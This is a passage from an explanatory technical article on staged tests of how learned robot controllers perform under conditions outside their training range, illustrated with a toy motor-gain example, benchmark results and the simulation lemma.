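# Staged tests of whether a learned controller adapts to conditions it was not trained on

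## What does it mean to test a learned controller outside its training conditions?

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a program that chooses the actions of a robot, vehicle or simulated body using a rule learned in training instead of a formula written by an engineer. The training can use recorded demonstrations, or trial and error in a simulator. It always happens under particular conditions, such as certain object weights, floor grip and camera positions. Robots in use wear out, pick up unfamiliar loads and work in rooms that nobody simulated. A staged test measures how performance changes as conditions move away from those in training. Evaluators run the controller in a series of environments that differ more and more from the training conditions, usually without giving it any signal that something has changed.

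In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that much work in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error) scored controllers in exactly the environment where they were trained. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) found a problem with relying on such scores in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they varied properties such as a simulated robot's mass between training and testing, choosing an algorithm by its training score led to the wrong choice for the changed conditions.

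### Episodes, returns and conditions

A controller runs in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and outputs an action. The action changes the state of the world, and the new state produces the next observation. An episode is one run of the loop, from a starting state to a time limit or some other end.

At every step, a scoring rule assigns a number, the reward, to what just happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. (Many textbooks give later rewards less weight, but this doesn't affect anything below.) Tests of robot arms tend to use the success rate instead, which is the share of episodes that meet a yes-or-no criterion. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), for example, is a benchmark that uses this measure for tabletop tasks such as putting a soup can in a basket.

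To talk about changed conditions one needs a whole family of environments. Kirk and colleagues index the family by a variable c, which they call the context and which means the same as "condition" here: everything about the environment that an evaluator can set. It may be one number, like friction, or a long list. Fix c and one ordinary environment remains. The expected return of controller π in that environment is

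J(π, c) = E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ],

where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps, and E stands for the average over whatever is still random, such as sensor noise. Training draws c from one set of values and testing draws it from another. The objective that Kirk and colleagues define averages over the test set to get a single number. A staged test keeps J as a function of c, because the interesting part is where performance starts to fall and how steeply.

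### A motor of unknown strength

A system with one line of arithmetic makes this concrete. Let x be the distance from a target, so that the controller's job is to bring x to zero, and let u be the command it sends:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t).

The condition is a single number, b, which is the strength of the motor. At b = 1 the system moves exactly as far as commanded, and at b = 0.5 it moves half as far. A negative b means the motor is wired backwards. Control engineers call this system an integrator with unknown gain and have studied it for decades. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986) computed a control law for it.

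Suppose that b ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and that training produced the fixed rule u = −x: command a move equal and opposite to the current error. This is a sensible thing to end up with. In the middle of the range, at b = 1, it reaches the target in one step. Substituting the rule into the system gives

x(t+1) = (1 − b)·x(t),

so each step multiplies the error by (1 − b), and ten steps multiply it by (1 − b)¹⁰. The error shrinks only if 1 − b lies between −1 and 1, which means that b must lie between 0 and 2. At b = 2 exactly, every command overshoots by the full amount and x flips sign forever.

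If x starts at 1 and the reward after each step is minus the square of the new error, the rule scores as follows.

| Motor strength b | Error multiplier per step | Size of error after ten steps | J(π, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (edge of the training range) | −0.5 | about 0.001 | about −0.33 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | about 0.35 | about −3.7 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | about 2.6 | about −33 |
| −1 | 2 | 1,024 | about −1.4 million |

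Testing a controller on new conditions inside the training range measures interpolation, and testing it on conditions outside that range measures extrapolation. The error is 0.001 or less for every b between 0.5 and 1.5, so interpolation tests would never reveal that the rule breaks down at 2. As b increases past 1.5, the rule first gets slower and then, somewhere between the second and third rows, becomes worse than doing nothing. An evaluator who stopped at 1.9 would see a slow controller and might reasonably expect it to be slightly slower at 2.1.

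The choice of score matters even in this toy example. If success means ending within 1% of the starting error, the rule succeeds at 1.5 and fails in the other three rows, and the success rate counts errors of 0.35 and 1,024 equally as failures. Averaging J over the four rows does account for the size of the errors, but the mean is about −350,000 and practically all of it comes from the reversed motor, so the other three rows barely affect it.

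Real conditions vary in more than one dimension, which makes the distinction between "inside" and "outside" less clear. A test can put mass outside its training range and leave friction inside. A test can also pair familiar values in an unfamiliar way, which a list of separate ranges would miss. For example, if training included only heavy objects on rough floors and light objects on slippery ones, a heavy object on a slippery floor would be a new combination. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from the simpler inside and outside cases.

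### Before the episode or during it

Evaluators also choose when to make the change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* defines a static shift as one that the evaluator sets before the episode and holds fixed throughout, and a runtime intervention, or runtime change, as one that occurs while the controller is acting. For example, a motor with b = 1.9 from the first step is a static shift, while a motor whose b goes from 1 to 1.9 at the fourth step is a runtime change. The formalism of Kirk and colleagues does not allow c to vary within an episode, so covering runtime changes requires reading c as a schedule that gives the condition at each step.

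A controller often succeeds at different rates under a static shift and a runtime shift of the same kind, and either one can be harder. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested the robot policy LingBot-VA on changes to the position of the receiver, the thing an object has to go into or onto. The policy succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the receiver was somewhere new from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved mid-episode. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of static episodes and 60.8% of runtime ones. The benchmark matched these pairs only by the kind of change, so differences in severity may account for some of the gap.

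### Tolerance and adaptation

The rule u = −x does well at b = 1.4, but it has not adjusted to the stronger motor. Its commands differ from those at b = 1 because x takes different values, while the mapping from x to u stays the same. This is tolerance, meaning good performance from a fixed rule that uses no evidence about the change.

A controller adapts when it changes its behaviour in response to what it observes and performs better under the new condition as a result. For example, a controller could estimate b from the movement its own commands produced and scale later commands to match. It could then bring x to zero even with the motor wired backwards. Control engineers have long distinguished robust control, which uses one fixed law that works as long as the unknown quantities stay within stated bounds, from adaptive control, which changes the law as the system runs.

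A learned controller can adapt through further training, which changes its weights (the internal numbers that training sets). A controller with memory can also adapt within a single episode while its weights stay fixed, as Kirk and colleagues note. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) gives a strict definition of this second kind of adaptation, in which the weights stay fixed and the model uses the history of its interaction to infer hidden features of the task and improve its later actions. Taking extra text or data as input qualifies only if the input carries evidence that can improve later decisions.

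*In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a controller can adapt by where the new information is held. If the weights stay fixed, the information can be in material that people supply (such as a demonstration), in a running internal state, or in past episodes that the system looks up. If the weights change, it can be in temporary weights that adjust during use or in updated weights that carry over to later tasks. Working robots use several of these methods. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes Rapid Motor Adaptation, which compresses recent readings from a robot's own body into one vector that steers the policy, and RoboTTT, which rewrites some of the policy's weights based on 8,000 steps of history. It also describes a legged robot that walks better after its early falls because its input includes the record of those falls.

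*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a close physical counterpart of the motor example, using simulated robots whose bodies had changed in ways that no camera image shows, such as an arm that moves only half as far as commanded. Five existing policies, with their weights unchanged, averaged 27.8% success across eleven such changes. The researchers then added a component that compares the robot's intended and actual motion and corrects the next commands. If the arm covers half the distance, the component sends larger commands. Average success rose to 62.9%. The policy itself is no more adaptive than before, so whether "the controller" adapted depends on whether that term includes the correcting component.

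Half strength is harmless to the rule u = −x, which still gets the error down to 0.001 in ten steps, but it badly damages the performance of far more sophisticated robot policies. Part of the reason is probably that the rule measures x again after every command, while the robot policies send commands in batches and so have fewer chances to detect and correct a shortfall.

### Five places where a change can enter

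Motor strength is only one kind of thing that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, get a full list by writing out the probability of everything that happens in one step of the loop. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, that probability is a product of five factors:

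p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

Each factor can change while the other four stay as they were. (The first one counts as a source of change only at the start of an episode, since after that the dynamics determine the state.) In physical terms:

- The starting state changes if a mug stood on the left of the table in training and stands on the right in the test.
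- The observation changes if a technician replaces the camera, so that the same scene gives a different image.
- The execution of the policy changes if engineers round off its internal numbers to fit it onto a cheaper chip, and the same observation then leads to a different action.
- The dynamics change if the object is heavier, the floor is more slippery, or a worn motor delivers less force.
- The reward changes if the operator of a delivery robot begins to penalise slow trips more heavily and collisions less.

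A disturbance that alters a command after it has left the controller belongs to the dynamics, not to the execution of the policy, so b is a dynamics parameter. "Robust to visual changes" could mean at least three things, because a wall that is a new colour from the start is part of the starting state, lighting that moves during the episode is part of the dynamics, and a tilted camera is a change of observation.

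Unlike changes to other test conditions, a new reward rule cannot affect the behaviour of a controller that has fixed weights and does not receive the reward as an input. It changes only the controller's score. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* avoids this issue by keeping the task and its success criterion the same across all its changes.

Which algorithm adapts best can depend on which factor changes. Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal. They changed one factor after episode 250 and let training continue to episode 400, so the test measured adaptation through further learning. When the change displaced the agent's view by one cell, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% before the change to 44% after it, while PPO's rose from 73% to 76%. When previously still obstacles began to move, DQN fell only to 80%,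 while PPO dropped to 46%. An evaluator who tried only one of these changes would have recommended the wrong algorithm for the other. The averages come from only five runs each, and the runs varied considerably, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps of around thirty points in opposite directions. PPO also scored higher under the displaced view, and DQN under the moving obstacles, on the study's shift adaptation score, which combines the level of performance with the speed of recovery.

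Wibowo and colleagues conclude that researchers who claim robustness should specify which factor changed, when it changed and which particular changes they tested. They classified eleven earlier studies by these criteria, and none had tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the execution of the policy. The eleven were chosen as illustrations, not through a systematic survey.

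## How is a staged test suite built?

Before running any tests, an evaluator has to decide what will change, by how much, and what will count as success. The decisions come roughly in this order:

1. Choose which properties of the environment will vary.
2. Fix the range that each property takes during training.
3. Set the stages, which are groups of test environments at planned levels of difficulty.
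4. Keep the task and the success criterion the same at every stage.
5. Check that success is possible in every test environment.
6. Tune the controller on one set of environments and compute its final score on another.

The first choice limits what the results can show. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes 42 kinds of change but doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness, so a high score on it is no evidence that a robot can lift a heavier can of soup. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) advise evaluators to base the choice on the variation they expect where the controller will be used.

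### From one environment to many

The last step on the list is the oldest. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues worried that designers could fit their learning programs to the test environment. One of their examples was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car has to get to the top of a hill. Researchers already knew the best policy for it, so a designer could build that policy in and outscore any program that actually learned. A well-meaning designer can do a milder version of this by adjusting settings until they suit one simulator. Whiteson and colleagues called this environment overfitting. Their remedy was to draw many environments from a distribution, let designers tune on some of them, and score the resulting programs on others.

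A staged test can be open or secret. In an open test, the controller's designers know the distribution of test conditions and can sample from it freely. In a secret test, they get only a fixed set of examples, and a trusted third party runs the final test. Secrecy protects better against overfitting but is hard to maintain for years, so secret tests probably suit competitions better than long-term comparisons of algorithms.

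*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) applied a related idea to small two-dimensional worlds, moving the obstacles between training and testing. A year later the AI company OpenAI released CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes nine agents that trained on anywhere from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then played levels they had never seen. Even agents trained on 16,000 levels did worse on new levels than on their training levels. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so CoinRun measured interpolation. The coin always lay at the end of the level, and other researchers later tested what happened when they moved it. OpenAI's researchers extended the approach to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

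### Deterministic, Random and Extreme

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tested extrapolation. Their results are dated because they concern small networks and the algorithms of that time, but the design is simple enough to show every step.

The researchers used six simulated control problems. CartPole requires balancing a pole on a cart, Acrobot requires swinging up a two-link pendulum, and Pendulum requires holding a single-link pendulum upright. MountainCar is the problem that Whiteson and colleagues had criticised. HalfCheetah and Hopper are walking robots with two legs and one leg respectively. In each problem, they varied two or three physical properties, such as force, mass or friction, and kept the goal the same.

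Each problem came in three versions. In the Deterministic version every property stays at its default value. In the Random version the simulator draws each property afresh, at the start of every episode, from an interval around the default. In the Extreme version it draws each property from two strips, one on either side of the Random interval. For HalfCheetah the values were:

| Property | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
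|---|---|---|---|
| Power (multiplies the joint forces) | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1000 | 750 to 1250 | 500 to 750, or 1250 to 1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

The Random version represents the variety that developers could realistically train on, and the Extreme version represents unusual cases that appear only in use. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a controller trained on the defaults would struggle in Random and fail in Extreme. They therefore based the levels on expected failure as well as distance from the training conditions.

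Controllers were trained in each of the three versions and tested in all three, which gives nine pairings. Each pairing has a two-letter name, so RE, for example, means training on Random and testing on Extreme. A controller trained for 15,000 episodes and then faced 1,000 test episodes. Success on HalfCheetah meant walking 20 metres, whatever the robot weighed. A score based on reward would have been less fair, because moving a heavier torso takes more energy, which lowers the reward even if the robot walks just as far.

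Three numbers summarise the pairings:

- Default is the success rate on DD.
- Interpolation is the success rate on RR.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates, (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

A geometric mean penalizes uneven performance. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. DR belongs in the extrapolation score because a controller trained only on the defaults has a training range of one point. But the score then combines two kinds of controller, since only the one in RE was trained on varied conditions. A low score could mean that training on varied conditions didn't help outside their range, or just that the controllers trained only on the defaults did badly.

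### The results, and the trouble with RL²

Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for changing conditions. EPOpt is meant to produce a controller that tolerates such changes. After an initial period, it trains only on the worst tenth of episodes. RL² is meant to produce a controller that adapts. Its network has a memory and receives its own past actions and rewards, so in principle it can infer what kind of environment it is in. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six problems. The first three rows are for networks without memory.

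| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| PPO | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.79 | 46.32 | 33.54 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.22 | 29.93 | 21.36 |

PPO lost about 8 points between Default and Interpolation and another 22 at Extrapolation. On HalfCheetah the drop came almost entirely at Extrapolation, with scores of 96.62 at Default, 95.02 at Interpolation and 38.51 at Extrapolation. As with the motor, tests inside the training range gave almost no indication of the failures outside it. EPOpt improved on PPO overall, but it almost never learned anything when combined with A2C.

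In MountainCar, however, PPO scored higher on Extrapolation (90.21) than on Interpolation (84.12). Packer and colleagues suspected that their Extreme version, though further from the training conditions, contained many easy cases with a strong push and a light car. A map of the rewards supported this.

The main finding was that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. The bottom two rows don't show that learning to adapt fails, because RL² did badly even on Default, where there is nothing to adapt to. Most of the time it had not learned the task. RL² with PPO lost less than one point between Default and Extrapolation, but only because its score on Default was already so low.

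The networks with memory probably caused some of the trouble. Plain PPO fell from 78.22 to 26.51 on Default when the researchers gave it such a network. But memory can't fully explain the problem, because plain A2C still did well with the same change, scoring 81.25. Packer and colleagues also shortened RL²'s trials to one episode, so that RL² with A2C differed from plain A2C with memory only in its extra inputs. RL² still scored lower on Interpolation, at 65.19 against 72.22. The extra inputs should have helped RL² adapt, but they seem to have made it harder to train.

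The fairest comparison is on Pendulum, where RL² with A2C did learn the task. It scored 81.79 on Extrapolation, while plain A2C scored 79.58 with memory and 90.27 without. There is no sign of an advantage from adaptation here, although one easy problem is weak evidence. The study shows that RL² was hard to train in 15,000 episodes, but not how well a controller that had learned to adapt would extrapolate.

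In videos of HalfCheetah, the more successful controllers trained on varied conditions (the Random and Extreme versions) leaned forward and tended to take shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but harder to knock over. This looks more like tolerance than adaptation, since they walked the same slower way even under default conditions.

### The untested three quarters

The Extreme version puts every property outside its training range at once, so the suite lacks a test in which only one property is outside its range.

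For HalfCheetah, the size of the gap can be calculated from the box that contains every value in the table, with power from 0.5 to 1.3, density from 500 to 1500, and friction from 0.2 to 1.4. The Random interval covers half of each side, so the Random version fills ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 of the box. In the Extreme version, all three properties lie in the other half of their sides, which is another 1/8. The remaining 3/4 is never tested. One property is outside its training range in half of that remainder, and two are in the other half.

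With d properties, each split in half like this, the untested share is

1 − 2 × (½)^d.

The untested share of the box is one half for two properties, three quarters for three, and more than 99% for eight. These are shares of volume, not probabilities, since the conditions real robots meet are not spread evenly through the box. If anything, this makes the gap worse, because ordinary faults tend to come one at a time. For example, the joints stiffen while the motors and the torso stay as they were. HalfCheetah's most likely problems therefore fall in the untested part.

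Changing everything at once also hides the cause of a failure. PPO's 38.51 on HalfCheetah might come almost entirely from low power, from friction, or from some combination. Changes can offset each other too, as a strong push and a heavy car would in MountainCar.

### A fuller ladder

A better suite adds the missing stages. The motor example can show how, once it has a second property that can vary. Suppose that something also pushes the system by a constant amount w at every step, like a steady wind:

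x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w.

Let b range from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, as before, and w from −0.1 to 0.1. The controller is still the fixed rule u = −x, starting from x = 1. Success means ending within 0.25 of the target after ten steps, a criterion that the rule meets everywhere in the training range. For a fixed b and w, the position after t steps is

x(t) = w/b + (1 − b)^t × (1 − w/b).

As long as b is between 0 and 2, the last term dies away and leaves a permanent error of w/b. The rule then gives these results:

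| Stage | b | w | Size of error after ten steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Inside the training range | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | yes |
| One factor outside: motor | 0.4 | 0 | 0.006 | yes |
| One factor outside: wind | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | yes |
| Both factors outside | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | no |
| Runtime change at the fourth step | 1, then 0.4 | 0, then 0.2 | 0.49 | no |
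| Reversed sign | −1 | 0 | 1,024 | no |

The rule works with a weak motor or a strong wind, but not with both together, because a weak motor cannot hold its position against the wind when the commands are this small. A suite that tested only single changes would miss this failure, while one that tested only the combination would find it but wouldn't show that each change is harmless on its own.

Something similar may happen to real robot policies. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on a change to how an object fits into its container, and they succeeded in 70% to 88% of episodes. When only the object's appearance changed, they succeeded in 87% to 99%. If the two changes caused failures independently, the policies should have succeeded in 63% to 87% of episodes with both changes. They succeeded in 9% to 13%, although that figure needs checking because of questions about whether the tasks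 were solvable.

The runtime stage ends in the same condition as the stage before it, so that the two differ only in timing. Timing has little effect on u = −x, which has no memory, but a large effect on a controller that measures b and w in its first two steps and relies on those values for the rest of the episode. Such a controller passes every static stage in the table. In the runtime stage, it measures b = 1 and w = 0, settles on u = −x, and ends with the same error of 0.49.

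A runtime change also has to happen when it can affect the result. By the fourth step, x is already at zero and the rule is sending commands of zero. If the motor weakened or even reversed then, with no wind, x would stay at zero and the controller would pass. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* avoids this by tying each change to a phase of the task. For instance, the receiver moves after the robot has grasped the object and before it puts the object down.

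The reversed motor comes last because it differs in kind from the other stages. Without wind, the rule u = −kx multiplies the error by 1 − kb at each step. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2 when b = 1, and only if k is between −2 and 0 when b = −1. No value of k works for both, so the controller has to detect which way the motor is wired.

### Checking that every test can be solved

A failure is informative only if success was possible. At b = 0, between the weak motor and the reversed one, commands have no effect and every controller fails. Success can also be impossible when b is close to zero. If commands are limited to a magnitude of 3, ten steps can move the system by at most 30 × |b|. Without wind, a system starting at 1 must move at least 0.75, so no controller can succeed when |b| is below 0.025. An evaluator who drew b evenly from −1 to 1 would count a few impossible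 tests against the controller.

When the controller is not told about the change, the test must also be solvable without that information. The stage with b = 0.4 and w = 0.2 meets this requirement. The rule's first two commands, −1 and −0.8, take x from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.68, which are movements of −0.2 and −0.12. The wind contributed equally to both, so the difference of 0.08 must come from the difference of 0.2 between the commands. Therefore b is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, and w is 0.2. A third command of −2.2 then brings x exactly to zero. The same calculation works for the reversed motor. A two-step episode would be too short, because the controller would have to succeed before it had the evidence it needed, and even a perfect learner could fail.

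Robot tasks rarely allow this kind of proof. An evaluator can instead train a separate controller on the test condition and see whether it succeeds. Witty and colleagues did this with Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid. Filling in one segment in advance cut a trained agent's reward by a factor of about ten, although the change left the agent at least as close to finishing the level. The researchers trained other agents on each test condition to check whether the condition itself was hard. If a specially trained agent succeeds, the test is solvable, but a failure shows little because the training may have gone wrong.

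*LIBERO-Pro2.0* relied mainly on rules and human review. A new obstacle must leave a collision-free route, a moved object must stay within reach, and a dropped object must land where the robot can pick it up again. Of the 1,680 possible pairings of 40 tasks with 42 changes, 1,648 passed the checks. In each of six rounds of review, reviewers ran each of these pairings twice with a robot policy called π0.5 and inspected the videos, which totaled more than 82 hours.

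Success by any controller is firmer evidence than a review that a task can be done. Under one static change, to the timing of the robot's control loop, X-VLA succeeded in 71.7% of episodes and LingBot-VA in 86.7%, so the task was clearly possible. The other 15 of the benchmark's 17 policies each succeeded in at most 5%, and an evaluator who had tested only those might have suspected that the test was broken.

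No such success shows that the tasks can be done under the combined change of fit and appearance. All five policies scored close to 12.5%, which is what a policy would score by completing only one of the benchmark's eight evaluation tasks. Every policy also scored about 12.5% on two other combinations that include the change of fit. The policies may share a real weakness, or the changes may interfere with each other in the simulator and make seven of the eight tasks impossible. The six rounds of review don't rule out the second explanation, because they covered only the 1,648 single changes. A run in which a person or a planner completes each combined task would rule it out.

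### Keeping tuning apart from the final score

Every learning method has settings that someone must choose, such as the size of each update step. If the evaluator chooses the settings that do best on the final test, the test environments are no longer held out, even if the controller never trained in them.

Whiteson and colleagues showed how to avoid this in a small experiment. They tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each of three kinds of learning program on 25 environments, then ran the best version of each on 100 new ones. One program worked out the range of its sensor readings as it ran. It performed about as well as a "cheater" that was given the correct range for every environment, and clearly better than a program that used one wide range throughout. With a single familiar environment, the designer could have looked up the range in advance, and the ability to work it out would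 have seemed useless.

Packer and colleagues chose settings by the controller's success rate in the version it had trained in, so the three pairings in the Extrapolation score did not influence the choice. The Default and Interpolation scores may be slightly inflated, because each was measured in the same version used to choose the settings.

Separating tuning from testing is harder with physical machines. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that someone who wants to control one physical system usually has no similar systems to tune on. They could assemble a set of related simulators, but this was not standard practice, and nobody had worked out what biases it might introduce.

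Large robot policies add a further complication because they have already been trained. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves eight of its 40 tasks for evaluation, but its designers warn that the policies they tested may have already been trained on the original versions of those eight. A good score may then show only that a policy can handle a changed version of a familiar task, which is a weaker result than success on a new task under changed conditions.

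### A world built for controlled variation

The same complication affects the second step on the list, because an evaluator must know the training range to place a test outside it. One solution is to create the training data and the tests in the same small world.

A recent example is *ToyBlocks*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026. It simulates a robot arm and a set of blocks on a table. The arm can push, flip and stack the blocks, and letters and pictures on their faces allow tasks such as sorting. Block size, table height and other physical properties can vary from scene to scene. Ai2 kept the simulated world narrow so that researchers can change the training data or a model's design, repeat a test, and trace the cause of a failure.

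Software generates the training data. A planner breaks a task into short skills, orders them, and records the arm carrying them out, so nobody has to steer the robot by hand. Researchers can therefore decide exactly what to train a controller on. They might generate many demonstrations of pushing and few of flipping, then test the controller on tasks they kept out of training.

Recorded demonstrations also help show that a task can be solved, since any task the planner has completed must be possible. However, the software that produces the skills can use a block's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate from camera images. A demonstration made with that knowledge does not prove that a robot with only a camera could do the same. In some tasks, information the robot needs is even on the far side of a block, so the robot has to turn the block over before it can decide where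 the block goes.

To measure extrapolation, an evaluator has to keep some conditions out of training and save them for later stages. For example, the controller could train on medium blocks at a medium table height, then face large blocks, high tables, and large blocks on high tables in separate stages. If it trains on every block size that the simulator offers, later tests of block size measure interpolation, even though the scenes vary.

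## Should stages be ordered by the size of the change or by how often controllers fail?

An evaluator who has kept large blocks and high tables out of training still has to decide how to order the stages. The evaluator can order them by how far the settings move from their training values, how differently the changed environment behaves, or how often some set of controllers fails in it. These orderings often differ, even for changes to the motor.

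### Distance in parameters

When only one property changes, the obvious way to measure the size of the change is by subtraction. The training range for motor strength was centred on b = 1, so b = 0.1 and b = 1.9 are both 0.9 away. They are also equally hard for the fixed rule u = −x, since the error shrinks by 10% at each step in both cases. But at b = 2.1, only 0.2 further out than 1.9, the error grows at every step. The point where the error starts to grow can't be determined from the distance alone.

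The ranking also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Measured as a ratio, b = 0.1 is a tenfold weakening and by far the largest of the three changes, yet the rule works there and fails at b = 2.1. Subtraction gives the right order here only because the size of the rule's error multiplier, |1 − b|, equals the distance of b from 1. A more cautious rule, u = −0.5x, multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5b instead, which reverses the order of difficulty.

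| Motor strength b | Distance from 1 | Ratio to 1 | Multiplier for u = −x | Multiplier for u = −0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 times weaker | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 times stronger | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 times stronger | −1.1 | −0.05 |

The cautious rule also shrinks the error everywhere in the training range, though more slowly over most of it. So the hardest test can differ between two reasonable controllers with the same training range, and no scale for b can match the order of difficulty for both.

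With several properties, units become a problem as well. In HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged walker, torso density is around 1,000 and motor power around 0.9. If an evaluator simply combined the raw numbers, a trivial change of 1 in density would outweigh a change of 0.4 in power. The usual remedy is normalisation. Let m be the middle of a property's training range and h half the width of that range. Then

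z = (c − m) / h

is the distance of the setting c from the middle, in half-widths. Any value of z between −1 and 1 is inside the training range. For several properties, one can combine these into

D = √(w₁z₁² + w₂z₂² + …),

where the weights w express how much each property should count. Most people would set every weight to 1, but that is still an assumption: half the training range of one property matters as much as half the training range of another.

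The motor with wind shows how ordering by size can go wrong, because two conditions with the same D can differ in difficulty. Motor strength has m = 1 and h = 0.5, and wind has m = 0 and h = 0.1. Suppose the wind is 0.2 and the motor is either weak (b = 0.4) or strong (b = 1.6). In both conditions, |z| is 1.2 for the motor and 2 for the wind, so D ≈ 2.33. After ten steps, the rule u = −x ends 0.50 from the target with the weak motor and 0.13 from it with the strong one. The limit is 0.25, so the rule fails with the weak motor and succeeds comfortably with the strong one.

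D also depends on the training range. If training had included winds up to 0.2, z for the same wind would drop from 2 to 1. This makes D reasonable as a measure of how unfamiliar a condition is but poor as a measure of physical severity, and it gives the same test different distances for controllers with different training ranges. Where researchers pick the ranges by hand, as Packer and colleagues did for HalfCheetah, D also depends on their judgement.

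The effects of separate changes also don't add up predictably. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT on single changes and on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each. The policy consistently did worse on pairs than it would have if the two changes had caused failures independently.

### Distance in behaviour

An evaluator can compare what happens when a controller acts, instead of comparing settings. The simulation lemma, a standard result of this kind in reinforcement learning, limits how much one controller's return can differ between two environments.

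The lemma concerns returns that give later rewards less weight. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Suppose the two environments have the same states and actions. From a given state, add up the differences in probability over all possible next states, ignoring signs, and let ε_T be the largest total that can occur. If 1% of the probability moves from one outcome to another, ε_T is 0.02, because the 1% counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward. Then, for any controller, the difference between its returns V and V̂ in the two environments satisfies

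|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The squared term makes the bound very loose. With identical rewards and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 4,950 × ε_T. Moving 1% of the probability (ε_T = 0.02) therefore gives a bound of 99, when the return can't exceed 100. For any ε_T above about 0.02, the bound is larger than any possible difference in return.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to how the usual proof counts errors. The proof adds a fresh ε_T at every step, and over a long run the total exceeds all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap between the two environments instead. After one step, at least 1 − ε_T/2 of the probability still agrees, and after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ does. This share shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. The resulting bound is

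|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For γ = 0.99 and identical rewards, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Probability moved per step | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The new bound never exceeds 100, but it is still large for small changes, and Lobel and Parr proved that it can't be improved using ε_T and ε_R alone. In their worst case, a controller earns a reward of 1 at every step in the first environment. In the second, it has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave, so it loses about half its return. A walking robot that can fall and can't get up is in roughly this position.

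Most changes are milder than that, but ε_T doesn't distinguish between them. The motor example is an extreme case because it has no randomness. If b goes from 1 to 1.01, making the motor 1% stronger, any nonzero command always takes x to a slightly different place. The two sets of outcomes then don't overlap, and ε_T takes its maximum value of 2. Reversing the motor also gives 2, so ε_T is no use for ordering stages.

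### Two systems that look alike until someone closes the loop

Control engineers have a better distance for linear systems, and a textbook example shows why they need it. It comes from *Feedback Systems* by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, and JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, part of the documentation for a set of control-engineering software, works through it in code. The three systems are

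P₁ = 100/(s + 1),  P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²),  P₃ = 100/(s − 1).

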